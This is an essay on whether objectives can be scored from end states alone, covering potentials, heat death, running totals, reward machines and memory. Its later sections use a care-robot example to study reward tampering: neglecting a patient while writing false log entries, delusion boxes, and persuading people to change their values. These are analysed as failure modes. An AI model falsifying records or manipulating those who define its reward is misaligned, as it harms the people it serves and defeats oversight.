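Path-oblivious preferences ignore the route between a given start and a given end. Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh add *path-obliviousness* to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, and their exact condition also covers lotteries.

Suppose lotteries $L$ and $M$ start from one state, and $\tilde L$ and $\tilde M$ start from another. $\tilde L$ leads to the same end states as $L$ with the same probabilities, and $\tilde M$ matches $M$ in the same way. One gamble gives $L$ with probability $p$ and otherwise a lottery $N$. A second gives $M$ with probability $p$ and otherwise a lottery $K$. Path-obliviousness requires that the first gamble is at least as good as the second if and only if the same is true after $\tilde L$ replaces $L$ and $\tilde M$ replaces $M$. Changing the routes on both sides, and even their common starting point, therefore does not affect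 the comparison as long as each replacement leads to the same end states with the same probabilities.

Indifference between routes follows. Let $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ be two histories with the same start and the same end. Let $L$ and $\tilde M$ both be $\tau_1$, let $M$ and $\tilde L$ both be $\tau_2$, and let $N$ and $K$ be the same lottery. The independence condition lets us remove $N$ and $K$ from both sides, so $\tau_1$ is at least as good as $\tau_2$ exactly when $\tau_2$ is at least as good as $\tau_1$. By completeness, at least one of these comparisons is true, so both are, and the two histories are equally good.

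Path-obliviousness requires more than this indifference. A traveller who cares only about how far he ends up from where he started is indifferent between routes, and for any fixed start his preferences are reducible. But he prefers Rome to Paris if he sets out from London, and Paris to Rome if he sets out from Naples. The axiom rules this out, because changing the starting point reverses his preference.

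Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh then proved a theorem about worlds in which some state $s_0$ can lead to every other state. In such a world, preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if there is a function $\phi$ on states, a *potential*, such that the utility of any history $\tau$ from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$u(\tau) = \phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

The proof constructs $\phi$ in much the same way as a surveyor measures heights from a reference point:

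1. Path-obliviousness implies additivity, so if one history continues another, the utility of the whole is the sum of the utilities of the parts.
2. Give $s_0$ any potential, such as 0. For every other state $s$, choose a history from $s_0$ to $s$ and add its utility to $\phi(s_0)$ to get $\phi(s)$. It makes no difference which history we choose, because all of them have the same start and end and are therefore equally good.
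3. Now take any history $\tau$ from $s$ to $s'$, and put a history from $s_0$ to $s$ in front of it. The combined history runs from $s_0$ to $s'$, so its utility is $\phi(s') - \phi(s_0)$. The part in front has utility $\phi(s) - \phi(s_0)$. Subtracting one from the other leaves $\phi(s') - \phi(s)$ for $\tau$.

Conversely, if utilities are differences in potential, replacing the starting point changes both sides of a comparison by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Only the zero point and unit of $\phi$ are arbitrary.

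A hiker's net gain in altitude is a potential difference because it depends only on where the hike starts and ends, but the distance walked is not, because it also depends on the route.

This also explains Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh's contrast between chess and figure skating. A chess player can sacrifice a queen without making the win less valuable. But if judges scored a skater by a potential, any programme that ended in the same place and pose in which it began would be worth $\phi(s) - \phi(s) = 0$, the same as standing still.

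### The zero-loop test

The skater's programme is a *closed loop*, a history that returns to its starting state. The theorem implies that every closed loop is worth zero under path-oblivious preferences. So if someone thinks that even one closed loop is better or worse than nothing happening, their preferences are not path-oblivious.

Company on the ward fails the test. Suppose a patient who isn't close to death is alone at two o'clock, has a nurse's company from three to five, and is alone again at six in the same condition as before. Let the potential be 0 when the patient is alone and 5 when she has company. The nurse's arrival is worth +5, each further hour of her stay is worth $5 - 5 = 0$, and her departure is worth −5. The total is 0, and it would still be 0 if the nurse stayed all night before leaving. Raising the potential of company doesn't help, because the nurse's departure then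 subtracts as much as her arrival added.

The test comes from physics, where a force field is *conservative* if the energy needed to move an object depends only on where it starts and ends. *Visualizing Conservative Vector Fields*, a page of an Oregon State University physics textbook, explains that showing a field is not conservative is usually easy, because a single closed path with a nonzero total is enough. Showing that a field is conservative is harder, because the total has to be zero around every closed path.

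A dying patient never returns to an earlier state, so her history contains no closed loops and the test can't reject anything. We can still compare two routes that separate and meet again. Jenner and colleagues use such pairs to study reward functions, which assign a number to each step an AI agent takes during training. They call a pair of two-step routes with the same start and end a *diamond*, and the difference between their total rewards its *curl*. If the reward for each step is a difference in potential, every diamond has a curl of zero.

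Suppose a patient is awake and alone at two o'clock. At three she either has company or is still alone, and at four she is asleep in both cases. If the hour with company is worth +1, the hour alone is worth −4 and nothing else differs, then the curl, which is the difference in value between the two histories, is 5. Because the curl is not zero, no potential can produce these values.

The converse of the diamond test needs an extra condition. Jenner and colleagues proved that checking every diamond is enough if any two first steps from the same state can lead back to a common state after one more step each. Their proof also assumes that rewards are bounded and that later rewards count for slightly less than earlier ones. The number-line walker's world doesn't meet the condition on first steps. It has no diamonds with different routes, so its curl is always zero, but an endless walk to the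 right can still be worth more than an endless walk to the left.

### Which moment is the end?

Stopping earlier can bring one moment of a transient good into the end state, but it leaves out the rest. If the evaluation of the ten-day history stops on the evening of day five, the score can give full weight to the patient's comfort that evening but still gives none to her comfort on the other nine days.

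In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark considered the opposite choice, the end of time. He was writing about proposals to give an extremely capable AI system a permanent "final goal". Goals such as winning a chess game or driving to a destination are clear because their context and time horizon are limited. He argued that, quantum effects aside, a truly well-defined goal for the whole future of life would have to state how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time.

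He saw several problems with such a goal. Time may not have a well-defined end. If someone achieves the desired arrangement earlier, it will typically not last. Nobody knows which arrangement to prefer, because most possible arrangements contain no stars, planets or people, and humans have no experience of judging them.

Tegmark's problems are serious for an end-state utility, but a goal can be well defined without mentioning a final arrangement. For example, *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) represents the world as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change in discrete time steps according to fixed rules. It measures total welfare by adding up the welfare of every structure in the grid at every time step. This definition needs no last step, but the sum over an endless history may grow without limit, which makes some histories hard to compare.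 Someone also still has to define welfare, so Tegmark's question about what to prefer remains.

Someone might hope to keep an end-state score in a world without an end by letting the end recede into the future. Jenner and colleagues give a formula that shows what happens to a potential if later rewards count for less. They multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is less than 1, and adjust the reward for each step to $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. The total over $T$ steps is then

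$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

As $T$ grows, $\gamma^T$ approaches zero, and so does the end state's contribution if $\Phi$ is bounded. Every endless history from the same start therefore gets the same total, $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't influence its starting state, so this score gives it no reason to choose one action over another.

### The heat-death argument

Even if the universe has a final state, that state may be the same whatever anyone does. *Physical Eschatology* summarises one widely discussed forecast, based mainly on late-1990s work by the astrophysicists Fred Adams and Gregory Laughlin. In a universe that expands forever, ordinary star formation ends after about $10^{14}$ years. Protons decay after about $10^{37}$ years, destroying the remaining dead stars and planets. The last black hole evaporates between $10^{100}$ and $10^{130}$ years from the beginning, leaving a very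 thin gas of particles and weak radiation. Physicists call the state in which no usable energy remains *heat death*.

Suppose that every possible history from now on ends in this one macrostate, $x^*$. An end-state utility then gives them all the same number, $u(x^*)$, whether we comfort a patient or torture her, and whether a civilisation flourishes for a billion years or destroys itself tomorrow. A utility functional therefore meets the condition for reducibility in such a universe only if it gives every history the same value. Anyone who prefers one history to another must value something that happens before the end.

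By heat death, a cathedral and an hour of company will both be gone. A score of next week's state can register the cathedral, because it will still be standing, but a score of the state at heat death cannot. So if the evaluation runs long enough, the problem with end-state utilities extends far beyond fleeting experiences.

The physics behind the argument is uncertain. *Physical Eschatology* notes that nobody has confirmed proton decay or black hole evaporation by experiment. In an open universe, matter also approaches heat death without reaching it, so there is no last state to score. But if all histories approach the same macrostate, and small differences between states make only small differences to $u$, the histories' scores approach the same number.

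A universe that eventually collapses would have a more definite end. According to *Physical Eschatology*, its final moments would be the same whether it contained bright stars or only a thin soup of particles when the collapse began. The argument would fail if people could influence something that escapes both fates, such as the speculative "baby universes" that *Physical Eschatology* discusses, which separate from their parents. It would also fail if $u$ distinguished between microstates, since two thin gases that look alike may differ in the position of every particle.

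Some people accept the argument's conclusion and apply it to morality. *Our Actions Don't Matter in a Cosmic Sense*, Michael Shermer's 2018 column in Scientific American, quotes a debate between the theologian William Lane Craig and the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Craig argued that if there is no God and everything ends in heat death, the universe is "neither better nor worse for what we do". Kagan replied that torture matters to its victims even if it makes no cosmic difference.

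Craig's conclusion would follow if the value of the universe were the value of its last state. But that is the assumption in dispute, and heat death gives us no reason to accept it. Nagel similarly argued in "The Absurd" (also in *Mortal Questions*, 2012) that to know it won't matter in a million years whether someone is happy today, we would already have to know that it doesn't matter at all. We can predict that today's happiness will have no physical effect on the universe by then, but that doesn't settle what matters.

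Shermer argues that Craig used the wrong timescale, and that we should judge actions over days, months and years. This doesn't quite solve the problem. The evening on the ward is well within a human timescale, but a score of the ward that evening still leaves out the patient's afternoon. We have to stop scoring only the end, however near or distant that end is.

### Long-run averages

Engineers have met a similar problem in systems that run indefinitely, where the total reward may be infinite. They often use the long-run average reward per step instead, which they call the *gain*. The gain takes every step into account, so it isn't an end-state utility, but changing the rewards in any finite number of steps doesn't change it.

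If every day after the patient's death is worth 0, her average over $N$ days is $10/N$ if she has ten days with comfort and $-40/N$ if she has ten days without it. Both averages approach 0 as $N$ grows. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes policies that maximise the gain as arguably not very suitable in practice, because averaging makes a system's "transients" irrelevant.

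The usual remedy is a second criterion, the *bias*. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) defines it as the expected sum of the differences between each reward and the gain:

$$b = \lim_{T\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t - \text{gain})\right]$$

With a gain of 0, the bias is 10 with comfort and −40 without it, which restores the 50-point difference. In *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) developed an algorithm that maximises the gain first, then uses the bias to choose between policies with the same gain. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) describes an endless series of such criteria, each breaking ties left by the earlier ones.

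This order of priority ranks transient goods very low. A permanent improvement of 0.001 points a day outweighs any finite amount of comfort, because it raises the gain. But if every history ends in heat death and nothing there is good or bad, the gain is always 0. Every choice then depends on the bias, which is the total value of everything that happens before heat death.

### Scoring several checkpoints

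Another possible repair is to score the state at several times instead of once. For checkpoints at times $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_k$, the objective might be

$$U = u_1(s_{t_1}) + u_2(s_{t_2}) + \dots + u_k(s_{t_k})$$

This is often a sensible objective. In Maass and Kim's cancer model, for example, the intermediate rewards are checkpoints at the end of each treatment period. But its value depends on states before the end, so it is already a utility functional, and anyone who proposes it has accepted that the end state is not enough.

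A score based on checkpoints also leaves out whatever happens between them. The proof of the condition for reducibility still works if we replace "the same end state" with "the same state at every checkpoint". Such a score can therefore express an objective only if histories with the same state at every checkpoint always have the same value.

Suppose someone checks on the patient on days five and ten. In one history, she has comfort every day, for a total of 10. In another, she has it only on the days with a check, for a total of $2 \times 1 + 8 \times (-4) = -30$. The checks give the same results in both histories, even though the totals differ by 40 points. Each additional day with a check reduces the largest difference that can go undetected by 5 points. With a check every day, the score can match the daily sum exactly, but it then covers the whole day-by-day history.

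Frequent checks can still *measure* a history well. A patient's pain usually doesn't change completely from one minute to the next, so hourly readings may give a close estimate of the whole afternoon. They are less reliable for brief events, such as a minute of panic between two readings.

Random checks avoid fixed gaps. Suppose someone picks one of the ten days at random and multiplies that day's value by ten. With comfort every day, the score is 10. With comfort on only two days, the score has a 20% chance of being 10 and an 80% chance of being −40, so the expected score is −30. In both cases, a single check gives the true total on average, because every day is equally likely to be picked.

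An unpredictable end time has a similar effect. *World Potential Model* (2026) compares two three-step histories, using a potential that measures progress towards a goal. The potential is 1 at every step of the first history, and 0, 0 and then 1 in the second. The paper's formula gives them totals of 1 and $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ controls how much weight falls on the last step. With $\rho = 0.9$, the totals are 1 and 0.81, even though both histories end at the same potential.

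If the history has a chance of $1 - \rho$ of ending after each step before the last, the weights in this formula are the probabilities of stopping at each step, and the total is the expected potential at a random end. So an agent that cares only about the end state can have a reason to provide comfort at three o'clock if the end might come then. If the agent learns that the end will come at six, it loses that reason, although the patient would enjoy the company just as much.

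## Can the past be written into the final state?

The irreducibility proof depends on two histories that end in the same state. Someone who wants to keep end-state scoring can try to make the two histories end in different states. If the final state contained a record of the afternoon, the comforted patient's history and the lonely patient's history would end differently and could receive different scores. Control engineers routinely add such a record as a running total. A bolder reply, suggested by physics, is that the exact final state of the world may already contain a record of everything that happened.

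### Adding a running total

Take any additive objective with momentary value $r$. Define a new variable $x_c$ that starts at zero and grows at the rate $r$:

$$x_c(0) = 0, \qquad \dot{x}_c(t) = r(s(t), a(t), t)$$

The dot stands for the rate of change over time. A variable that starts at zero ends at the sum of all its growth, so

$$x_c(T) = \int_0^T r(s(t), a(t), t)\,dt$$

The right-hand side is the original Lagrange objective. The left-hand side is a Mayer objective because it is one component of the final augmented state. In discrete time, the rule is $z_{t+1} = z_t + r_t$ with $z_0 = 0$, so the final total $z_T$ is the sum of the rewards.

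For the patient with ten days to live, the end state is now an empty room and a total, which is 10 with comfort and −40 without it. The rule $u(\text{room}, z) = z$ depends only on the final augmented state and restores the 50-point difference. It also solves the medicine cabinet problem. If each leftover dose adds 0.01, comfort scores 10, withholding the medicine scores −39.9, and pouring it down the sink scores −40.

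The three standard forms are interchangeable, as *Optimal Control and Numerical Optimization Applied to Epidemiological Models* (2014) also shows, but the conversions differ in what they require. An end-state score $F$ becomes a sum without any new variable, because the changes in $F$ from step to step add up to the overall change:

$$F(s_T) = F(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[F(s_{t+1}) - F(s_t)\big]$$

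Going the other way, from a sum to an end-state score, generally requires the extra variable. Only path-oblivious preferences can do without it.

Engineers often make the conversion because their software needs it. *Optimal control and numerical software* recommends it for some problems. It also describes a three-year vaccination plan against rubella that minimises the integral of $100x_3 + u^2$, where $x_3$ is the infected share of the population and $u$ is the vaccination effort. In Mayer form, an extra variable tracks this integral as it accumulates, and the planner minimises the variable's value at the end of the third year. A planner who instead looked only at the final infected share would ignore everyone who caught rubella in the first year and recovered.

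*Analyzing a Maximum Principle for Finite Horizon State Constrained Problems* (2019) converts a problem with a trade-off over time into one that scores only the final state. The controller benefits from $x + u$ at every moment, with later moments counting for less. A positive $u$ helps immediately but reduces $x$ at the rate $au$, leaving less for later. The conversion adds a variable that starts at zero and accumulates the discounted benefit with its sign reversed, so the objective becomes minimising that variable's final value. This value still depends on how the controller balanced present against future benefits, so the new problem is no easier to understand than the old one.

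The method remains standard. *Geometric Conditions for Lossless Convexification in Linear Optimal Control with Discrete-Valued Inputs* (2025) uses it to plan how one spacecraft approaches another, and shows that the best controls for the converted problem are also the best for the original. The argument uses a variable's *co-state*, which measures how much a small change in that variable at a given moment would change the final cost. Adding one unit to the running total of cost at the end raises the final cost by one unit, so the total's co-state is 1 at that point. Nothing else in the system depends on the total, so its co-state is 1 throughout. Each moment's cost therefore has the same weight in both problems.

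### Rewards that depend on earlier events

Computer scientists face a related problem when the reward for a step depends on something that happened earlier. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove give the example of a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone has asked for it. You can't tell whether anyone asked for it just by seeing coffee on a desk.

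Bacchus and colleagues attach a label to each ordinary state, summarising whatever part of the past matters. The designer writes the reward conditions in a logic with terms such as "previously", "once" and "since". For each condition that might be true now, an algorithm works out what must have been true one step earlier, and it creates enough labels to keep track of these earlier conditions. Bacchus and colleagues proved that the best policy for the enlarged set of states gives the best policy for the original problem.

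In their small example, a reward is due whenever $Q$ is true now and $P$ was true two steps ago. On the ward, $P$ could mean that the patient is ringing for company and $Q$ that a nurse is with her. These give four ordinary states. If the nurse is absent, no reward is due this hour, so the label needs to show only whether the patient rang an hour ago. If the nurse is present, the label also has to show whether the patient rang two hours ago. The two states with the nurse absent therefore need two labels each, and the two with the nurse present need four each, which makes twelve augmented states.

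A *reward machine* does the same job with a small diagram of stages. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that should bring coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations on the floor. The machine starts in a "no coffee yet" stage and moves to another stage when the robot picks up the coffee. If the robot then reaches the office, the machine gives a reward of 1 and stops. If the robot steps on a decoration at either stage, the machine stops without giving a reward. The robot's best move from the same corridor depends on whether it has the coffee, so it has to consider both its location and the machine's stage, which together make up its augmented state.

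The reward can also arrive long after the event that earned it. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent finds platinum or gold but receives its reward only at the marketplace. The reward machine's stage records which metal the agent found. In one run the reward is 0 for six steps and 1 on the seventh. Earlier reward machines could output only fixed rewards, so they couldn't represent rewards with random noise. The 2025 paper generalises them to remove this restriction.

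These methods make the reward for each step depend only on the current augmented state, but they still add up the rewards over time. To score the last state alone, the designer would also have to add a running total to the state. The methods still show that the reply is quite general. Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh likewise suggest adding information about the past to the state when someone's preferences about the future depend on how the present came about.

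### How much memory does the state need?

Storing the whole history in the state always works, because every utility functional is then a function of the last state. But the number of possible states grows quickly, and ten days, each comfortable or not, give 1,024 histories. The daily sum requires far less memory, since it depends only on the number of comfortable days and so has eleven possible values, from −40 to 10 in steps of 5. An objective that depends only on whether she had at least one comfortable day needs a single yes-or-no entry.

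Some objectives require much more. Bacchus and colleagues show that each ordinary state needs at most $2^L$ labels, where $L$ is the total length of the reward conditions. This bound may be a large overestimate, but if a reward depends on whether the patient rang exactly $n$ hours ago, the state has to record whether the patient rang in each of the last $n$ hours, because each will in turn become the hour that determines the reward. That takes $2^n$ labels, or more than a million for $n = 20$.

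A reward machine has finitely many stages, so Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that it can't express a reward that depends on how many times something has happened if that number can grow without bound. A machine with one stage can reward each comfortable day as it occurs, but no reward machine can wait until the end of a stay of unknown length and then give the total reward. If the stay lasts exactly ten days, the designer can solve this by including a stage for each possible count.

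Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the smallest memory that a given set of preferences requires. Two histories can share a memory state if they meet three conditions:

- They have led to the same present physical state.
- The person is indifferent between them whenever the same plan follows both.
- They remain equivalent after any further step that is the same in both.

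Suppose two patients have each had three comfortable days out of five. Both have a total of −5, so under the daily sum they can share a memory state even if their good days fell at different times. An objective that depends on whether things are getting better or worse needs a separate state for each patient. Haskell's result holds for a finite period and for preferences that satisfy several conditions, including consistency over time. It reduces the memory as far as the preferences allow, but if there is no limit on how preferences can depend on the past, the state still grows with the length of the history.

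The agent may not need to remember the running total to act well. Under an additive objective, the total so far cancels out of every comparison between plans, so on day six the agent should make the same choice whether the patient's total is −20 or 5. The running total is needed only because the score is read from the final state.

### When the exact final state fixes the past

A physical law is *deterministic* if the exact present state fixes every later state, and *reversible* if it also fixes every earlier one. Newton's laws for idealised colliding particles have both properties. So does the quantum-mechanical equation for an undisturbed system, although physicists disagree about what happens during a measurement.

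Suppose the laws of our world are like this. Let $\Phi_t$ be the rule that takes the exact microstate of the world and gives the microstate $t$ steps later. Because the laws are reversible, this rule has an inverse, $\Phi_t^{-1}$, which goes $t$ steps back. For any utility functional $U$, we can then define

$$u(x) = U\big(\Phi_T^{-1}(x), \dots, \Phi_1^{-1}(x), x\big)$$

Here $x$ is the final microstate. Two different histories never end in the same microstate, just as the walker's routes on the number line never meet. The nurse's voice moved the air, which warmed the walls slightly, and the consequences never disappear completely. A function $u$ of $x$ alone can therefore give each history the same number that $U$ does, so every utility functional is reducible.

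The argument is valid. A small model shows what such a final state might be like. Suppose the only traces of what happened in the patient's room are in ten cells outside it, each of which ends up as 0 or 1. The first cell is 1 if day one was comfortable. Each later cell is 1 if that day differed from the day before. Someone who knows all ten cells can work out the whole history, starting from day one. Ten comfortable days leave 1000000000, and ten days of distress leave 0000000000. These histories differ by 50 points, but their final states differ in only one cell. Someone who can read every cell except the first can't tell these two histories apart.

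People can observe only macrostates. Some of the microstates that match "an empty, remade bed" follow from afternoons of comfort, and others from lonely ones. Although the laws take different microstates to different microstates, they can take different macrostates to the same one. A score that depends only on the final macrostate therefore gives both afternoons the same value, and the irreducibility proof still applies.

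A score that depends on the microstate can avoid this, but it has to be extremely sensitive. Two rooms that no instrument could tell apart might have scores of 10 and −40 because of tiny differences in the motion of air molecules. The heat-death argument assumed that small differences between states make only small differences to $u$, so it doesn't apply to the function that physics provides.

**The description of the final state must include everything the afternoon affected.** Light that leaves the patient's window at three o'clock is more than three billion kilometres away by six. A description that omits this light may not be enough to reconstruct the afternoon.

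The description of the final state must also include the agent. Suppose a robot puts a cup on the bedside table and later takes it away, leaving the ward exactly as it would have been if the cup had never been there. If the state describes the ward without the robot, the histories with and without the cup end in the same microstate, even though the laws are reversible. The difference is in the robot's battery, memory and position.

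Models of choice usually treat the agent's actions as inputs from outside. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) suggest that for an agent in the wider world, the state could be the state of the entire universe, as understood in physics. They also assume that the agent can freely choose its actions. These assumptions are hard to combine under strict determinism, because the exact initial state of the universe would already fix what the agent does. Each initial state would then have only one possible history, and every utility functional would be trivially reducible because there would be nothing to compare. For a more interesting claim, we have to compare the many initial microstates that fit what the agent knows.

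**Computing the score means reconstructing the history.** To find $u(x)$, someone would have to run the laws backwards from the final microstate, find that a nurse was sitting with the patient at three o'clock, and assign a value to that. Because $u$ is defined using $U$, if we changed our minds about how much comfort is worth, we would revise $U$ and $u$ would change too. Nothing about the final arrangement of molecules would explain why it was worth 50 points more than another.

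A defender of end states can reply that a function is a pairing of inputs and outputs, however it is computed. On that view $u$ is an end-state utility, as it is under the definition of reducibility. The argument from physics therefore shows that a complete final state can carry the information an objective needs, but not that the final state is what we value.

### Which description of the state?

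The running total and the reversible laws both work by changing what counts as the state. Whether an objective is irreducible therefore depends on how the state is described. The table applies this to the sum of the patient's ten days.

| What the final state includes | Can histories with different totals end in the same state? | Is the daily sum reducible? |
|---|---|---|
| The room | Yes, both leave it empty | No |
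| The room and the medicine cabinet | Yes, if someone pours the doses away | No |
| The room and the running total | No | Yes |
| The room and a full list of the ten days | No | Yes |
| The exact microstate of everything, under reversible laws | No | Yes |

The irreducibility proof is still useful, even though it never applies to a description of the final state that is long enough to include the past. People who propose an end-state goal usually have an ordinary description in mind, such as a cured patient or a car parked at its destination, and the proof shows what such descriptions leave out.

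A designer who writes the past into the final state still has to make all the value judgments that scoring the history would require. To define the running total, the designer must specify $r$ for every moment, which means deciding how good it is for the patient to be comfortable on day three. To use the microstate, the designer must supply $U$.

### Totals and records

In the augmented model, the rule $z_{t+1} = z_t + r_t$ is part of the definition of $z$, so only the value of what happens can change the total. The total is like the number of days it has rained in London since 1900. That number is a fact even if nobody counted, and forging the weather records wouldn't change it.

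A hospital can't read such a total directly, so it keeps a record. Let $\ell_t$ be the total in a physical log. Its rule is

$$\ell_{t+1} = \ell_t + r_t + e_t$$

where $e_t$ covers every change that doesn't reflect the value of the day, such as a slip of the pen, a missing entry or a lie. The log matches the true total only if these errors add up to zero. An agent that wants to raise $z$ has to make the patient's days better. An agent that wants to raise $\ell$ can do that or can increase $e_t$.

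Scoring the final value of the running total $z$ still evaluates the history, because that value is by definition the sum over the history. The log $\ell$ is an object that exists at the end, so scoring it evaluates the end state. The mathematics of state augmentation looks the same in both cases, and a designer can easily start with a proof about $z$ and end up building a system that maximises $\ell$.

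A total stored in the agent's own memory has the same problem as one stored in a log. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, note that theoretical models usually give an agent a perfect memory of everything it has done and observed. But a real agent's memory is part of its environment, which can modify it. A relative's memory of the afternoon is also a record that the environment can modify.

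### An agent that is scored on the ward log

Suppose a care robot looks after the patient for her last ten days. Each evening it makes one entry in the ward log, worth +1 for a comfortable day and −4 for a day of distress. After her death, the robot's score is the total in the log plus 0.01 for each unused dose of medicine.

| What the robot does | Value of the ten days to the patient | Total in the log | Doses left | Score |
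|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives comfort, writes true entries | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Withholds comfort, writes true entries | −40 | −40 | 10 | −39.9 |
| Withholds comfort, writes false entries | −40 | 10 | 10 | 10.1 |

The log improves on the empty room because it puts comfort 49.9 points ahead of neglect, as long as the entries are true. But the robot scores highest by neglecting the patient and writing ten false entries. This beats honest care by only 0.1 points, the value of the medicine it saves. The advantage would be much larger if the log accepted any number of entries, because comforting someone takes hours, whereas a robot that needs a minute for each entry could write 60 in an hour.

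Independent checks can help a great deal. Suppose an inspector has probability $q$ of discovering what happened and correcting the log before anyone computes the score. False entries then have an expected score of $10.1 - 50q$, so honest care is better if $q$ is more than 0.002. If each unused dose is worth 1 instead of 0.01, false entries have an expected score of $20 - 50q$, and $q$ must be more than 0.2. Records can therefore work well when falsifying them gains little and checks are reliable. But the inspector also relies on evidence such as staff reports and blood tests, and an agent that could alter this evidence would make $q$ smaller.

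### Reward tampering

Everitt and colleagues study this problem in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise the rewards it receives. They distinguish the *intended reward*, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the *observed reward*, which the agent actually receives. *Reward tampering* occurs when the agent inappropriately influences the process that produces the observed reward. The agent can tamper with the information that goes into that process, as when the robot writes false entries, or with the program that converts the information into a reward, as when a robot changes the weight of an entry from 1 to 100.

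Tampering differs from exploiting a badly chosen reward. The robot nanny that pushed a child into a lake to earn a second rescue did not tamper with the scoring process. The process had accurate information about where the child was, but the rule for adding up the scores was faulty. In the ward log example, the rule for adding up the days may be exactly right while the information is false.

An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so would increase its observed reward. False entries in the robot's log meet both conditions. Everitt and colleagues look for such goals by drawing diagrams of what influences what. If no chain of influence leads from the robot's actions through the log to its reward, influencing the log can't be an instrumental goal. If there is such a chain, the goal is possible but not certain, because the diagram doesn't show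 the strength or direction of the influence. The log might, for instance, be so secure that the robot's actions never change it.

An agent could also falsify what it observes. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a *delusion box* between an agent and its environment that lets the agent change its observations however it chooses. A robot with such a box could make its camera show a smiling patient wherever it pointed.

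Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates their argument for a reward-seeking agent. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $P$ be the probability that the agent assigns to the box being real. If the box exists, using it brings a constant reward of 1, so using it is worth at least $P$. Let $r$ be the average reward the agent expects without using the box if the box is real. If the box isn't real, the reward for not trying it is at most 1. Not using the box is therefore worth at most $rP + (1 - P)$. Using it is certainly better if

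$$P > rP + (1 - P), \qquad \text{which means} \qquad P > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.8, the agent will prefer the box once it is more than about 83% sure that the box exists. It can become as sure as it likes by exploring. Ring and Orseau made similar arguments for agents that seek a goal or try to predict their observations, but argued that an agent that seeks knowledge would not consistently use the box. Hibbard notes that these arguments, though formal in style, are not complete proofs.

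### Scoring what probably happened

Hibbard proposes that an agent use its observations and actions to learn a model of the world, and then compute utility from what the model implies instead of directly from its observations. He compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and judges from this that they are reasonably happy. A delusion that distorted his beliefs about the dogs would make him worse at looking after them, so he has a reason to avoid it.

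In mathematical terms, let $h$ be the record of the agent's observations and actions, $q_0$ the model it has learned, and $z$ one possible history of the model's internal states. (This $z$ is a whole sequence, unlike the running total above.) The utility is

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

The formula scores each history that might have occurred and weights the score by that history's probability. It is therefore a utility functional that allows for uncertainty about the past.

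Suppose the robot on the ward has written ten false entries. Its model includes its own actions, so it knows that it never treated the patient. It gives a 2% chance that she was comfortable for all ten days anyway, and a 98% chance that she was in distress throughout. The utility is $0.02 \times 10 + 0.98 \times (-40) = -39$, whatever the log contains. If the robot has treated her and is 95% sure that the treatment worked, the utility is $0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-40) = 7.5$, so it no longer does better by writing false entries.

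The proposal depends on the quality of the agent's model. The designer has to describe patients and comfort before the agent has learned that model, and the descriptions may fail to match anything in it. Hibbard supported the proposal with examples but did not prove that it works for a broad class of agents. In a short summary, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he adds that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems than self-delusion. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

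An agent with an accurate model could still interfere with the people whose values define its utility, for example by persuading the patient to want whatever is cheapest to provide. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls this corrupting the reward generator. He proposes evaluating outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at a different time, so the patient's values on day one could determine the worth of day ten. This removes the advantage of changing her values later, but it would also ignore a sincere change of mind.

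A log remains useful under an objective like Hibbard's. Everitt and colleagues show that when information can affect an agent's reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only instrumental reason to influence it is to make it more informative. Suppose the robot's reward depends on the patient's actual days, and it reads the log each morning to choose her dose. A false entry would lead it to choose the wrong dose, so it has a reason to keep the log accurate. But a designer training the robot has to calculate its rewards from records made by sensors or staff. If the robot can influence those records and learns to maximise the calculated rewards, it may again have a reason to falsify the records.

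## Can memory stand in for the experience?

A patient's memory of her treatment is also a record, and probably the one people use most. When we ask a friend how a dentist visit went, she answers from memory. Her answer depends on the state of her mind after the visit, so it is an end-state measure of an experience that is already over. If memories were accurate, asking people afterwards would be an easy way to score a transient good.

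Psychologists test this by comparing two quantities. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad each moment is while it lasts. *Remembered utility* is how good or bad the person later judges the whole episode to have been.

### An experiment with cold water

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, each student kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while a hidden pump warmed the water to about 15 °C. Some students had the short trial first and others the long one. During both trials, they used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14.

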